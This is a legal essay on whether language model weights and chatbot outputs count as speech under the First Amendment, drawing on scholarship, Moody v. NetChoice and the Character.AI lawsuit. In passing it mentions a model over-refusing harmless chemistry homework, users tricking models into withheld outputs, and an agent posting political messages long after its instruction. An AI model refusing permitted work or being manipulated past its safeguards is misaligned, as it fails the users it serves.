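He concludes that laws on the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny. But he notes that national security laws sometimes survive strict scrutiny, and that the rules on libel, obscenity and trade secrets would still apply to language models.

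The two sides agree about most of the technical facts. They disagree about which of those facts count under the First Amendment.

### Does it matter that nobody writes the weights?

The premise is correct about the individual numbers. But Paradis answers that people choose the training data. Researchers, including Paradis in his doctoral thesis, have written at length about the subtle judgments this involves. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give starkly different results from one trained only on MSNBC's. He cites *Financial Times* reporting that Chinese developers remove "problematic information" from their training data and keep lists of sensitive keywords. The Communist Party has also released a chatbot whose model represents Xi Jinping's political philosophy. These examples are hard to reconcile with the claim by Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein that people have "virtually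 no meaningful influence" over what weights might communicate. Developers can influence a model's general slant even if they cannot predict its particular answers.

Whether that influence makes the weights the developer's speech is less certain. Paradis relies on the Supreme Court's statement in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case on social media feeds, that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive. He asks at what point encoding speech in a model would remove its protection. Protection might end when the recipient can no longer see what was selected. A social media user sees which posts the company chose to show and in what order. A person who downloads weights receives none of the training documents and cannot tell from the numbers which ones the developer kept or left out. Paradis could reply that the model's answers indirectly reveal those choices. That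 reply works well for a model built to represent one outlook, but less well for one trained on as much of the public internet as its developer could collect.

His analogy with copyright has a similar gap. Copyright law protects a compilation because of the compiler's choices in selecting and arranging the material. But The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models*, a guide for researchers, describes whether copyright covers model weights at all as an open question. It notes that American copyright law excludes any process, system or method of operation. The analogy supports protection for the curated dataset more clearly than for the weights an algorithm derives from it.

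Even if Paradis is right about editorial judgment, courts would not necessarily apply strict scrutiny. Music has full First Amendment protection, but in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) the Supreme Court treated New York City's control of concert volume in Central Park as content-neutral and upheld it under intermediate scrutiny. A law that applied to every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would be similarly neutral, since a developer could train on any text it liked. Paradis would compare it to a limit on the resolution of images, which restricts what an artist can show. His argument is stronger against a capability ban than against a computing threshold, because the ban may depend on what the model can tell people.

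### Does it matter that nobody can read them?

The weights in Rozenshtein's illustration came from a randomly initialised network, so they had no meaning to find. He says a trained network's weights would be no easier to interpret, which is surely true of a commercial model. A model with seven billion weights would fill 3.5 million pages at 2,000 numbers to a page, and a person who read them all would learn almost nothing.

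Paradis's point about encoding rules out any simple requirement that speech be readable in its raw form. Nobody reads the pits in a compact disc or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable, and a digital photograph is a list of numbers until software displays it. He admits that language models abstract their data far more than ordinary compression does and generally do not convey distinct ideas as a sentence does, but he sees no reason in existing doctrine why either fact should matter.

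Model weights differ from a compact disc in what decoding them produces. A compact disc player returns the same recorded song to everyone, and courts can protect the disc because it carries that song. Rozenshtein treats video games similarly, since he would protect the sale of a game because of what the player gets from it. When somebody runs a set of weights, the result depends on that person's prompt and may be text that nobody has written or thought before. Protection for the weights would have to come from the model's outputs or from the people who use it. Those are serious claims, but they would not make the file itself a message from its developer.

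Weights may also become readable through interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model's internal numbers do. In 2024, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein wrote that leading experts had needed months and a lot of computing just to begin unpacking a medium-sized model. In September 2025, Mark and Scher wrote that the field largely does not understand how models work inside. As evidence, they cite a social media post by Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. They date the post to March 2025, but its identification number places it in June 2024, so it offers little evidence about progress since then.

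In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models reached some of its answers. For example, when the model wrote rhyming verse, it picked a likely rhyme first and then wrote the line leading up to it. The method gave the researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It involved running the model and training a second network, easier to interpret, to stand in for part of it, rather than reading the weights file.

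Work of this kind makes the premise less accurate, since skilled people can now get some ideas out of a model, but it weakens the legal argument less. Rozenshtein already allowed for "sophisticated computational analysis" as a way to understand weights, and Kerr's padlock analogy still applies, because the researchers are learning how the model works. A geologist can learn a great deal from a rock with the right instruments, but that does not make the rock speech. The researchers' published findings are certainly speech.

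Interpretability research supports the case for coverage by giving people a reason to send each other weights to study, as cryptographers sent each other source code. A judge who followed *Corley* could treat weights exchanged by interpretability researchers like object code shared by programmers. That would not help most people who download a model, since they want to run it. The argument would change more if engineers learned to write particular ideas into the weights by hand and their colleagues could read those ideas back out. Weights would then be much like source code, and the first two premises would be harder to defend.

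### Data or instructions?

Paradis is right that a weights file contains no commands. The inference program does the arithmetic, and the same program can often run many different models. He points out that computer designers treat the distinction between data and algorithms as fundamental, and that two classic processor designs, the von Neumann and Harvard architectures, differ in how they separate the two.

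Rozenshtein had addressed a version of this argument in April, the claim that weights are scientific data, like the raw readings of a seismograph or a DNA sequencer, which are just as hard to understand by looking at them. He was willing to suppose that the First Amendment protects scientific data, but he argued that people mainly use weights as part of what they give a computer to make it perform inference, rather than as a description of anything.

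He has the stronger argument on this point. Two models that share an inference program can differ enormously in what they can do, entirely because of their weights. Calling the weights file data does not make it less functional. A design file for a plastic pistol is also data, in the sense that it describes a shape. Blackman and Flores stress that their clients made the same allegation, calling the gun files "mere information stores", and the Third Circuit did not find it enough. The charts to which Krause compared code also only hold information.

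Rozenshtein's argument is weaker where he requires the expressive role to outweigh the functional one, a test that none of the appeals courts has adopted. The Second Circuit accepted that the First Amendment covered the DVD program without weighing the two roles, and the Third Circuit excludes only code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. A file that thousands of people run and a few dozen people study might therefore qualify. He also writes that courts have avoided treating the transmission of object code as protected expression, but this overlooks what the court said in *Corley* about programmers who share it with each other. Weights might still count as speech even if they resemble object code.

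Mark and Scher rest heavily on the same comparison. The majority in *Bernstein* left open whether object code is expressive, though Mark and Scher say the Ninth Circuit determined that it is not. Their other reasons are better. They point out that graduate courses teach the training and inference algorithms, while nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one. They also compare a language model to a skyscraper. The plans communicate ideas among architects, engineers and masons, but the First Amendment does not protect the lift shafts. They state but do not fully answer the main objection to this analogy, which is that a language model's function is to produce expression, so its working parts may be inseparable from its expressive ones. According to a note accompanying Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, the paper is mainly Mark's work and lies outside the expertise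 of the team that supervised it, and readers should take it as a starting point.

The most recent academic argument against First Amendment coverage depends little on whether anyone can read the weights. In *Securing the Weights*, a conference paper from April, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) contend that weights are predominantly functional and that people do not use them to communicate, and they conclude that distributing weights is conduct. They would handle outputs separately, through the rights of the people who read them. This lets them reject protection for the weights without denying it to the text a user sees. They also cite security research on weights as valuable operational assets that someone might steal or misuse, but this adds little, because an unpublished manuscript or the master copy of a film is also worth stealing. Their more important claim, that people do not use weights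 to communicate, is factual, and a plaintiff with good evidence could dispute it.

Others still argue that AI models are themselves speech. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a 2026 commentary on the discussion site LessWrong, mentions a new round of people making this argument, including Preston Byrne. The author favours much broader free speech protection than courts now give but doubts that the argument will get far, since the government already regulates many kinds of speech.

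### Pleading a case about weights

Under the Third Circuit's 2026 ruling, a developer challenging a limit on publishing weights would have to show from the start of the lawsuit that the law burdens a use of the weights that communicates ideas. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protection for their code, depending on how expressive judges find it. The result for weights would depend heavily on who sues and what they can allege.

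Suppose a university laboratory trains a small language model on children's books to study how it learns grammar, and publishes the weights with a paper. The state then bans publishing any weights without a licence. The laboratory could identify the file, name other groups that have downloaded it to repeat the measurements, and explain that a written description cannot report the exact result of the training. That is close to the evidence about cryptographers that persuaded the majority in *Bernstein*, and it answers most of the questions on Judge Krause's list. The state would reply that the paper is the communication and the weights are only the apparatus. Resolving that dispute would require evidence, so the laboratory would at least have a good chance of getting past the pleading stage.

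A large company that sued over its most capable model might do worse. If it said only that the weights embody human knowledge and culture, its complaint would probably fail, as the gun-file plaintiffs' general claims did. To use Paradis's theory, the company would need to plead facts about its editorial choices: which sources it included or left out, why, and how a person who downloads the model could notice those choices. xAI's suit against California's disclosure law suggests that some companies would not want to make those facts public.

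The Supreme Court could change this rule if it takes the gun-file case. Blackman and Flores ask it to protect "communicative" code without further proof, but a developer would still have to persuade a judge that weights communicate. A victory for the petitioners would therefore help publishers of source code more than publishers of weights.

### Four cases

A tiny network in a textbook is the clearest case of weights that are speech. For example, a page might explain how a network can detect whether exactly one of two switches is on. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results, and turns on if the total passes a threshold. The first neuron gives each switch a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 0.5, so it turns on if either switch is on. The second has the same weights but a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only if both are on. The third gives the first neuron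 a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, with a threshold of 0.5, so it turns on only when exactly one switch is on. The network has only nine numbers, so a student can check it by hand.

Every court that has considered code would protect that page. The same would be true if the nine numbers came from a training run, because the author prints them to explain something and the reader understands it. So the absence of a human writer cannot decide the matter alone. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein can accept this, since they say only that weights will "almost never" be anyone's expression. The textbook example differs from a commercial model in size and in how people use it.

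Suppose a company openly releases a research paper, its training code and the weights of a very capable model, and a statute forbids releasing the weights. The paper and the training code have strong claims to First Amendment coverage, because engineers write them for each other. Some people who download the weights will study them, but many will only run them. A judge who followed *Corley* would probably find the weights covered because some people study them, then apply intermediate scrutiny because the statute regulates what the file does. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein would be content with that outcome, since they argue that a law like SB 1047 restricts weights because of the capabilities they give people, not because of anything they express. The company would respond that some of those capabilities consist of telling people things, and would ask for strict scrutiny.

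The company's users might have a better claim than the company. Rozenshtein replies that they can turn to the cloud, which is true of most people but not everyone. Chilson and Whitehair report that the Abundance Institute builds its own tools on Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, because it is cheap and because the institute takes positions on AI policy that may conflict with those of the big developers. Such an organisation would be worse off if the only models left were ones that a company could withdraw or alter. Whether the loss was enough to make the law unconstitutional would depend on which open models remained available. A ban on only the few most dangerous ones would leave it many alternatives.

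Protesters can make their point without posting a whole model. Alec Muffett, who called Rozenshtein's article "poppycock" on his blog, predicted that people would be printing weights on T-shirts by 2026, as campaigners did with encryption code in the 1990s. A shirt with a few lines of numbers and a slogan is speech, and it cannot be used to run a model. Posting the complete file is harder to defend as speech. An engineer who uploads a banned model under the heading "No licence for mathematics" plainly intends a message, and some people would understand it. But in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) the Supreme Court was reluctant to treat conduct as expressive when observers need accompanying speech to understand its message, and most people who found the file without the heading would think that someone had shared a model.

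Even if uploading model weights to protest licensing counts as expression, the government could probably win under the O'Brien test, because the weights are equally dangerous whatever the engineer who uploads them thinks of licensing. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein compare a ban on such uploads to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. The engineer would have a strong defence if prosecutors charged only people who posted weights in protest and ignored those who posted them for business.

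The argument about weights matters least for a model that people can reach only through an interface. The developer doesn't send the weights to anyone, so they cannot be a message to the public, and the machine that loads them is the kind of recipient that *Corley* excludes. Paradis's theory would still apply, at least in part, because he objects to limits on creating language models as well as on distributing them. The First Amendment protects writing a diary that nobody else will read, but a developer, unlike a diarist, cannot claim to know the content of what it has made. If the government ordered the interface shut, the developer would do better to argue that at least some of the text the model produces is the developer's own speech.

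## Whether developers speak through AI outputs

A developer that sells access to a model can argue that the model's answers are the developer's own speech. If an AI company speaks through its chatbot as film studios and game companies speak through their products, a law restricting what the chatbot may produce restricts what the company may say. Salib explains in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that a safety law forbidding instructions for making a toxin but allowing instructions for making bubble bath would then face strict scrutiny, because the two differ only in content. He thinks a ban limited to the most dangerous outputs, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, might survive. But he expects that an effective law would also have to restrict similar outputs, because users can often trick a model into producing something close to what its developer trained it to withhold,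 and he doubts that courts would accept so broad a rule.

Developers influence a model's outputs in several ways. They choose the text it learns from and can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They can have people rate its answers and then train it to produce more of the kind rated highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They can also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and run filters that block some outputs. But nobody at the company writes a particular answer, or normally reads it before the user does. The dispute is over whether the developer's earlier choices are enough to make the answer the company's speech.

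### The newspaper analogy

In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, Volokh (2024) argues that an AI company resembles a newspaper publisher. He accepts that current AI programs have no self to express, but their developers curate training data, fine-tune models and build in safeguards to suit their own preferences, and some advertise "uncensored" models. A publisher tries to report reliably on current events by hiring reporters and setting procedures for them, while an AI company tries to produce reliable answers by selecting data and correcting the model with human feedback. Volokh doesn't think this difference in method should matter, though he considers users' rights a stronger ground for First Amendment protection.

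The newspaper analogy is incomplete because a newspaper's reporters are speakers themselves, and an editor has usually read an article before it runs. AI outputs have neither, so the claim that the developer is speaking rests entirely on the general direction it gives the model. Volokh says his point is stronger for products that companies build on top of a general model. That seems right, because a company that designs a chatbot to teach one church's doctrine has a much clearer message than one that designs an assistant for everyone.

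Lawyers made similar arguments about simpler software. In 2013 Stuart Minor Benjamin argued that an algorithm's results are its creator's speech if they transmit a substantive message. He thought a search engine that favours pages with many incoming links expresses its creator's opinion that links are a sign of quality. Tim Wu objected that people build search engines, like other machines, to perform tasks. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo sided with Benjamin in a 2019 article on bots, the automated accounts that post on social media. They argued that a person who programs a bot to repeat a political slogan is speaking, and that greater distance between the person and the bot's words should not reduce the First Amendment's scope. Salib points out that Benjamin was more cautious. He allowed that an algorithm might one day stop reflecting human decisions about what to produce, and that no human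 would then be sending a message.

In the TechFreedom paper *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) makes the fullest recent case that developers speak through AI outputs. He treats the choice of training data, the goals of later training and the guardrails as editorial decisions. His evidence is the reaction in early 2024 when Google's image generator produced Asian Vikings and Black Nazis. People were angry with Google, he argues, because they understood that the pictures conveyed opinions that Google controlled, and Google soon made different choices. Anger at a company does not prove that its product is speech, since consumers also blame carmakers for faulty brakes. But these critics objected to what the pictures implied about history, so their anger is better evidence of speech than a complaint about a brake.

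FIRE's *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* gives a similar list of protected choices: training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and output filters. Some of these resemble speech much more than others. A system prompt is written text and can state a message outright. The choice of training data, like the weights in Paradis's argument, is a weaker basis for protection when the model is general-purpose.

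### What the Supreme Court decided in Moody

Both sides cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media companies could moderate posts. The justices sent the cases back because the lower courts had not properly analysed the claim that the laws were invalid in all or most of their applications. A majority still explained how the First Amendment applies to a feed like Facebook's. They confirmed that curating other people's speech is expressive, which is the point Paradis relies on, and added that a state may not interfere merely because it wants a different balance of views. The majority thought it made no difference that the platforms carry most of what users submit, or that nobody would mistake an individual post for the platform's own opinion. Barthold concedes that the Court did not strictly need this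 explanation to decide the cases, but notes that the majority wrote it to guide the lower courts.

The majority did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave, without applying the platform's own standards. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that if people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects their decision even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure that a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave a large language model to decide what is hateful. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, raised a similar doubt because even the people who build such systems don't fully understand the systems' decisions. Volokh therefore counts four justices who have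 suggested that moderation by AI may get less protection. They only raised the question, and they were discussing the removal of posts, not the writing of new text.

Barthold thinks Barrett's question is unhelpful because judges would have to decide how much human choice is enough. An editor may run an article on a gut feeling or as a favour to a friend. Barthold also relies on *Hurley* (1995), in which the Court protected the organisers of a Boston St. Patrick's Day parade, who let in almost everyone but excluded a gay group. He would ask only whether the product is expressive, provided that a person made some choice "somewhere along the chain". But people make choices in the history of every machine, so his condition excludes almost nothing, and courts would no longer consider who is speaking. That may suit a reader who wants the text, but a developer who sues as a speaker still has to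 show that it is speaking.

*Moody* helps developers with part of that task. The Court recognized the platforms' compilations as their own expression, while the individual posts remained the speech of the users who wrote them. By analogy, a developer's strongest claim is to its overall policy on which subjects its model avoids and what slant it gives to others. A state that ordered every chatbot to present both parties' views on every issue would interfere with that policy much as Texas interfered with platforms' feeds. The analogy gives much weaker support to a claim over any single answer, because that answer did not exist when the developer set its rules.

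### A system built to say anything

Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston and advises the Center for AI Safety, wrote his article before the Court decided *Moody*. He begins with video games, which the Supreme Court protects because their makers communicate ideas through them. In *Papers, Please*, the player is a border agent in a totalitarian state. The game's creator may let the software generate some scenes at random, but she has to make sure they don't present the regime as humane and dull scenes don't drown out the theme. Similarly, the creator of a bot that spreads praise of Donald Trump doesn't need to choose the wording of each post, but has to pick the message and exclude other messages. If the bot reposted messages at random, nobody would be communicating a view of Trump through it.

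Salib argues that the makers of general AI systems want a system that can produce text on any subject, and do not pick a message or try to narrow the outputs to fit one. GPT-4 can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, an American crop pest, but Salib thinks it very unlikely that any engineer at OpenAI knows anything about the insect or wants to send a message about it. A model may also produce views that its makers reject. If a Claude model names Paul as its favourite Beatle while everyone at Anthropic prefers George, nothing has gone wrong, whereas a Trump bot that praised Joe Biden would be broken. Sometimes a model's answer will match its developer's opinion, but Salib considers that a coincidence.

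He adds that a developer who did want to speak this way would find it very hard. A language model needs an enormous amount of text to produce coherent sentences, so the developer has to start with a system that can produce text on nearly any subject. Fine-tuning and RLHF can then give it knowledge, a style or some general values, but they can't limit it to one message. A model that a Buddhist has trained to reflect Buddhist values will still produce text about the weather, mathematics and the history of the Yucatán. Salib compares this training to bringing up a child. If a mother teaches her daughter to be kind and the girl says she loves her Aunt Jennifer, whom the mother can't stand, nobody thinks the girl's words are her mother's message.

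Salib accepts that training a model might be expressive, for example when a person rates an answer to show approval of an idea. He also accepts that a company adopts an output as its own speech when it posts it on its website. A safety law could therefore block the release of a model that produces the formula for a new chemical weapon without forbidding the company to publish the formula. The law would regulate the model's generation of the formula, which he doesn't consider speech by the developer.

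Salib's argument is persuasive about most individual answers, but it requires too specific a message. In *Hurley*, the Court said that speech does not need a narrow, easily summarized message, and gave Jackson Pollock's paintings as an example. Under *Moody*, a compiler's disagreement with individual items doesn't defeat its claim either. Salib could answer that Pollock looked at each canvas before he exhibited it, and that a platform's rules apply to posts that already exist. That answer preserves his conclusion about the rootworm, but it relies more on the developer having no chance to review the text than on the breadth of the system.

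The comparison with parents is weaker. A mother doesn't give her daughter written instructions for every conversation or withdraw her from the public after a bad one, as a developer can with a model. The daughter also has her own speech rights, which a model does not, so nobody needs to rely on her mother's.

### Certainty and intent

Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy reach the same conclusion through a test they call "speech certainty", which Navaroli describes in *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* (2026). Under this test, something is speech only if the speaker knows what he said when he said it. They argue that this rules out all output from systems trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a model's internal numbers little by little to reduce its errors. The test would exclude spam filters as well as chatbots.

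This test is simpler than searching for a message. It distinguishes the programmer of a slogan bot, who knows what it will post, from the developer of a chatbot, who doesn't. But it also excludes some human speech. A poet who draws words from a hat in front of an audience doesn't know what the next line will be, and a court would surely protect the performance. The test is also hard to reconcile with *Moody*, since platforms enforce many of their rules with software that has learned from examples. On a strict reading, a platform that used such software to remove Nazi posts would have no speech claim, although the majority treated that kind of removal as an editorial choice.

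Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that speech, under the First Amendment, requires a person who intends to convey something. The First Amendment protected the black armbands that students wore to protest the Vietnam War, for example, but it does not protect the scraps of black cloth that a garment factory throws away. They argue that a general model's answers lack this intent, because the model has no intentions and its developers don't intend it to convey any particular message.

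Hardly anyone claims that a chatbot has constitutional rights, so their point about the model settles little. The developer's intent matters more. They concede that developers make "opinionated decisions" about which data to include, which questions to refuse and what to filter, but say that the model is only an abstraction of those decisions. They also limit their argument to general models and allow that an output may be speech when the developer directs the model to produce that particular output. They say an "insignificant filter" would not be enough, but don't explain what makes a filter significant.

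They make a better practical point, which is that they know of no large AI company that has claimed its model's outputs as its own speech. Google even tells users that Gemini's suggestions don't represent its views. Companies have a reason to avoid the claim, because it could weaken their defense under Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for information that somebody else provides. Volokh thinks Section 230 would not protect AI companies, because their programs compose the text themselves, and a company that called the outputs its own speech would make that conclusion harder to argue against. However, Branum (2026) says in *If AI Outputs Aren’t Speech, Who Has to Prove They’re Human?* that no court has yet decided whether Section 230 covers chatbots.

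Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, tries to find a middle position. He treats a chatbot's output as a derivative of human expression until systems train mostly on machine-made data or run without human direction. He would have judges decide case by case, using evidence such as the share of training data that people wrote. That evidence might show that human thought lies behind an answer, but not that the thought is the developer's, since other people wrote nearly all of the data.

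### Who must prove that a text is human

Most of these arguments allow that a person can make a machine's words her own by choosing, editing or adopting them. Branum, who works on free expression at the Center for Democracy and Technology, objects that nobody could apply a rule that counts only human speech across the internet. Readers usually can't tell from a text whether a person wrote it. The law would need a way to attribute disputed texts and a rule for cases where nobody can.

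Branum imagines a state that requires a conspicuous label on machine-generated election advocacy but not on the same words from a person. In her example, a campaign volunteer tells an AI agent to promote a candidate, and weeks later the agent is still writing and posting its own messages. The state would have to decide whether the volunteer's instruction makes those messages human speech. AI-detection software can't settle that, and OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because it was inaccurate. Records attached to a file can show which tools made it, but not who stands behind its claims. A credential proving that a real person owns the account doesn't prove that the person wrote the post. She fears that officials would settle for checking identity instead, forcing people to give up anonymity to speak, and that courts would treat this as a side effect of regulating machines.

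The difficulty of telling human text from AI text is a strong objection to rules on what people may post, but it has little force against a law addressed to a known AI company, because nobody doubts where the chatbot's answers come from. Branum acknowledges this, and adds that judges in a single lawsuit can examine prompts, edits and logs. Salib also avoids much of the problem by leaving users free to publish whatever AI text they adopt as their own. A frontier AI rule that applied only to a developer's own tests and releases would not require anyone to sort human posts from machine posts, but one that also covered platforms carrying AI text would.

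### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling on chatbot outputs came from a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot's maker, Character Technologies, and Google in federal court in Florida for defective product design and negligence, among other claims. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), they compared the chatbots to video game characters that players talk to.

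On May 21, 2025, Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She wrote that the decision depended on how Character.AI resembles other media that the First Amendment protects, so naming those media wasn't enough, and that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She drew on Barrett's concurrence in *Moody* and saw no human expressive choice behind the outputs. As Reason notes, she only declined to call the output speech "at this stage", although Courthouse News reported that she had found that language models are not speech.

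Conway ruled on a motion to dismiss, where a judge asks whether the complaint would state a valid claim if its factual allegations were true. She had no evidence yet about how the company chose its data, trained the model or wrote its instructions, which are the facts a developer would need to support an editorial claim. She could have returned to the question once both sides had gathered evidence. She also let the company assert its users' right to receive the outputs, so the First Amendment remained at issue.

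FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged an immediate appeal and called Conway's reliance on Barrett's concurrence misplaced. Barthold makes the same criticism, arguing that Barrett was only asking questions. The criticism of Conway's reasoning is fair, though her refusal to decide was as tentative as the concurrence. The parties settled in January 2026, before any higher court could review the ruling, and a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other judges.

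Other judges will soon face the question. According to FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, one tracker lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A widow who blames ChatGPT for helping the gunman has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

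### A candidate, an insect and a refusal

Suppose a company writes a system prompt that tells its chatbot to praise one Senate candidate whenever the election comes up. The company doesn't know the exact words users will see, so it fails a strict test of speech certainty, which is a reason to doubt the test. On every other view, the company has a good claim to be speaking. It chose the message and took steps to have the chatbot deliver it, as Salib requires of the maker of a Trump bot, and Atkinson and colleagues allow that a developer may speak through outputs it directs. Salib might object that the message gets lost because the chatbot also discusses pasta and mathematics, but a law against praising the candidate would still target the message. If the campaign itself wrote the prompt for a model it rents, the campaign would be the speaker and the developer would only be its supplier.

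Now suppose a farmer asks the same chatbot how the western corn rootworm mates. Volokh could argue that the company, like an encyclopedia publisher, wants to give accurate answers on every subject. But an entomologist wrote the encyclopedia's entry and an editor accepted it, while the AI company could truthfully say it had no idea what the chatbot would answer. If a state banned chatbots from discussing insects, the company could still object under *Moody* that the state was choosing its topics for it. Its claim that the sentences about rootworms were its own speech would be much weaker, and the farmer who wanted to read them would be the better plaintiff.

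A refusal is different because the developer has decided what it doesn't want its product to generate. Suppose a company trains its model to decline requests for jokes about an ethnic group, and a state then orders chatbots to fulfil every lawful request. This is close to Barrett's easy case, in which people choose what to exclude and a machine carries out the choice. Salib's comparison with a well-brought-up child fits less well here because the company has ruled out a specific kind of text rather than just teaching good manners. A filter can't turn all the model's other answers into speech, but that doesn't matter here because the company objects only to having its product write the jokes.

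That claim weakens as the developer's instructions become vaguer. If the company tells the model only to avoid "harmful" content and leaves it to determine what counts as harmful, Barrett's harder question applies again. If the model refuses to help with harmless chemistry homework because the training went too far, the company can't call that refusal an editorial choice, since it never wanted it. The company's rules and training records would be the best evidence of what it chose.

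Most large AI companies already try to stop their models from helping people build weapons, so a law requiring models to refuse such requests would seldom override the companies' editorial policies. A company that challenged the law as a restriction on its own speech would have to tell the court which of the prohibited answers it wants to give.

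## The rights of users to ask, listen and create

A chatbot has no First Amendment rights, and its developer may be unable to prove one in its answers. Many scholars therefore look to the rights of users, who read those answers even if nobody speaks through the chatbot. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, notes that some scholars think users' rights protect AI outputs "at the very least", while others deny outputs that protection. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that denying this protection would cut human agency out of a new kind of communication.

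Users can claim a right to receive information and a right to use tools to make their own speech. Lawyers call the first a listener right, even when the person is reading. A student could claim the first right when she asks a model to explain the Electoral College, and the second when she has it shorten her letter to a senator.

### From talking machines to their audience

In 2016 the law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton published "Siri-ously?", an article about future computers that would speak without human direction. They argued that such speech could help people govern themselves, look for the truth and take part in a shared culture, and that existing doctrine posed few obstacles to covering it. *AI & Freedom of Speech* (2026), a preprint that revisits the argument, traces it to the courts' growing attention to listeners and to a wish to limit government suppression of speech.

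Salib objects that all of this is also true of Belgians, who have no First Amendment rights while they are in Belgium. This is a good objection to giving the machine rights, but it does not defeat the audience's claim, because an American may have a right to read a Belgian's book even if the Belgian has no right to send it.

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) base their case for protecting AI output mainly on the rights of its audience. They argue that the reasons for protecting speech apply to readers as well as writers, whether the aim is to help voters decide, to help people find the truth, or to respect people who think for themselves. Courts already protect advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda largely for the audience's sake. Some courts hold that the dead have no constitutional rights, but a law against reading Machiavelli would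 still violate the rights of living readers.

The Supreme Court gives advertising less protection than other speech. Volokh and colleagues attribute this to two features of advertising, not to any weakness in protection based on listeners. An advertiser can easily check claims about its own product, and the profit motive keeps it advertising even under regulation. Neither reason applies to most AI answers.

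### The cases on receiving information

*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) is the closest precedent for a right to hear from a source that has no rights. A federal law made Americans ask the post office before it would deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it burdened the addressees' First Amendment rights. *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) explains that Justice Brennan, in a concurrence, noted that the senders were foreign governments whose own claims were doubtful. The addressees had First Amendment claims of their own, so they did not need to rely on the senders' claims.

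In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed a man's conviction for keeping obscene films at home and called the right to receive information and ideas "well established". But in *United States v. Reidel* (1971), it refused to extend *Stanley* to a man who mailed obscene material to willing adults. A person's right to have material at home therefore does not always give anyone a right to supply it, at least when the material is unprotected.

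In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors challenged the government's refusal to admit Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist they had invited to speak. A statute barred visas for advocates of communism, and the Attorney General refused to waive it, saying that Mandel had abused an earlier visit. Mandel had no right to enter, so the professors claimed a First Amendment right to hear him. The government argued that they could read his books, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument because face-to-face debate and questioning offer something that books do not. People who use a chatbot to ask follow-up questions could make a similar argument. The professors still lost, because the Attorney General had given a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason.

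Two later cases give more weight to listeners' interests. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising prescription prices, relying heavily on customers' interest in knowing them. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), it struck down a limit on corporate spending in referendum campaigns. It said that the worth of speech in informing the public "does not depend upon the identity of its source", without deciding how far a corporation's own rights extend. Because the Court also applied a demanding form of review, *Bellotti* is the best precedent for the claim that an audience's interest can justify strong protection.

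### A ban on criticising the president

Sunstein imagines a law that forbids AI to make negative statements about the president, whether true or false, but allows praise. China published draft rules in April 2023 that included a similar ban on negative statements about the country's leaders. If Sunstein's law applied to people, courts would strike it down at once as viewpoint discrimination. It is harder to say whose rights the law violates when it applies to AI, which has no rights of its own.

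He considers three answers. The first is that the First Amendment forbids viewpoint discrimination regardless of who is speaking, which he doubts because a violation needs a victim. The second is that the victims are the people behind the AI. That works for a filmmaker who uses AI to make images, but less well for a system that acts on its own. He remarks that if the government silenced Frankenstein's monster, it would probably not violate Dr. Frankenstein's rights. The third, which he finds most secure, relies on *Mandel*, which recognised the rights of listeners although the speaker had none. On that basis, the law is invalid as long as Americans engage with the AI, and a law that forbids AI to discuss foreign policy at all is presumptively invalid.

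He extends the logic to the Magic Eight Ball, a toy that gives a stock answer when shaken. He thinks a law requiring the toy to answer favourably whenever someone asks about the president would also be unconstitutional. Few people learn anything from a Magic Eight Ball, so the audience's interest explains little of what is wrong with this law. The law is objectionable because of the legislature's reason for passing it, and that reason would be just as bad if a court decided that chatbots are not speakers.

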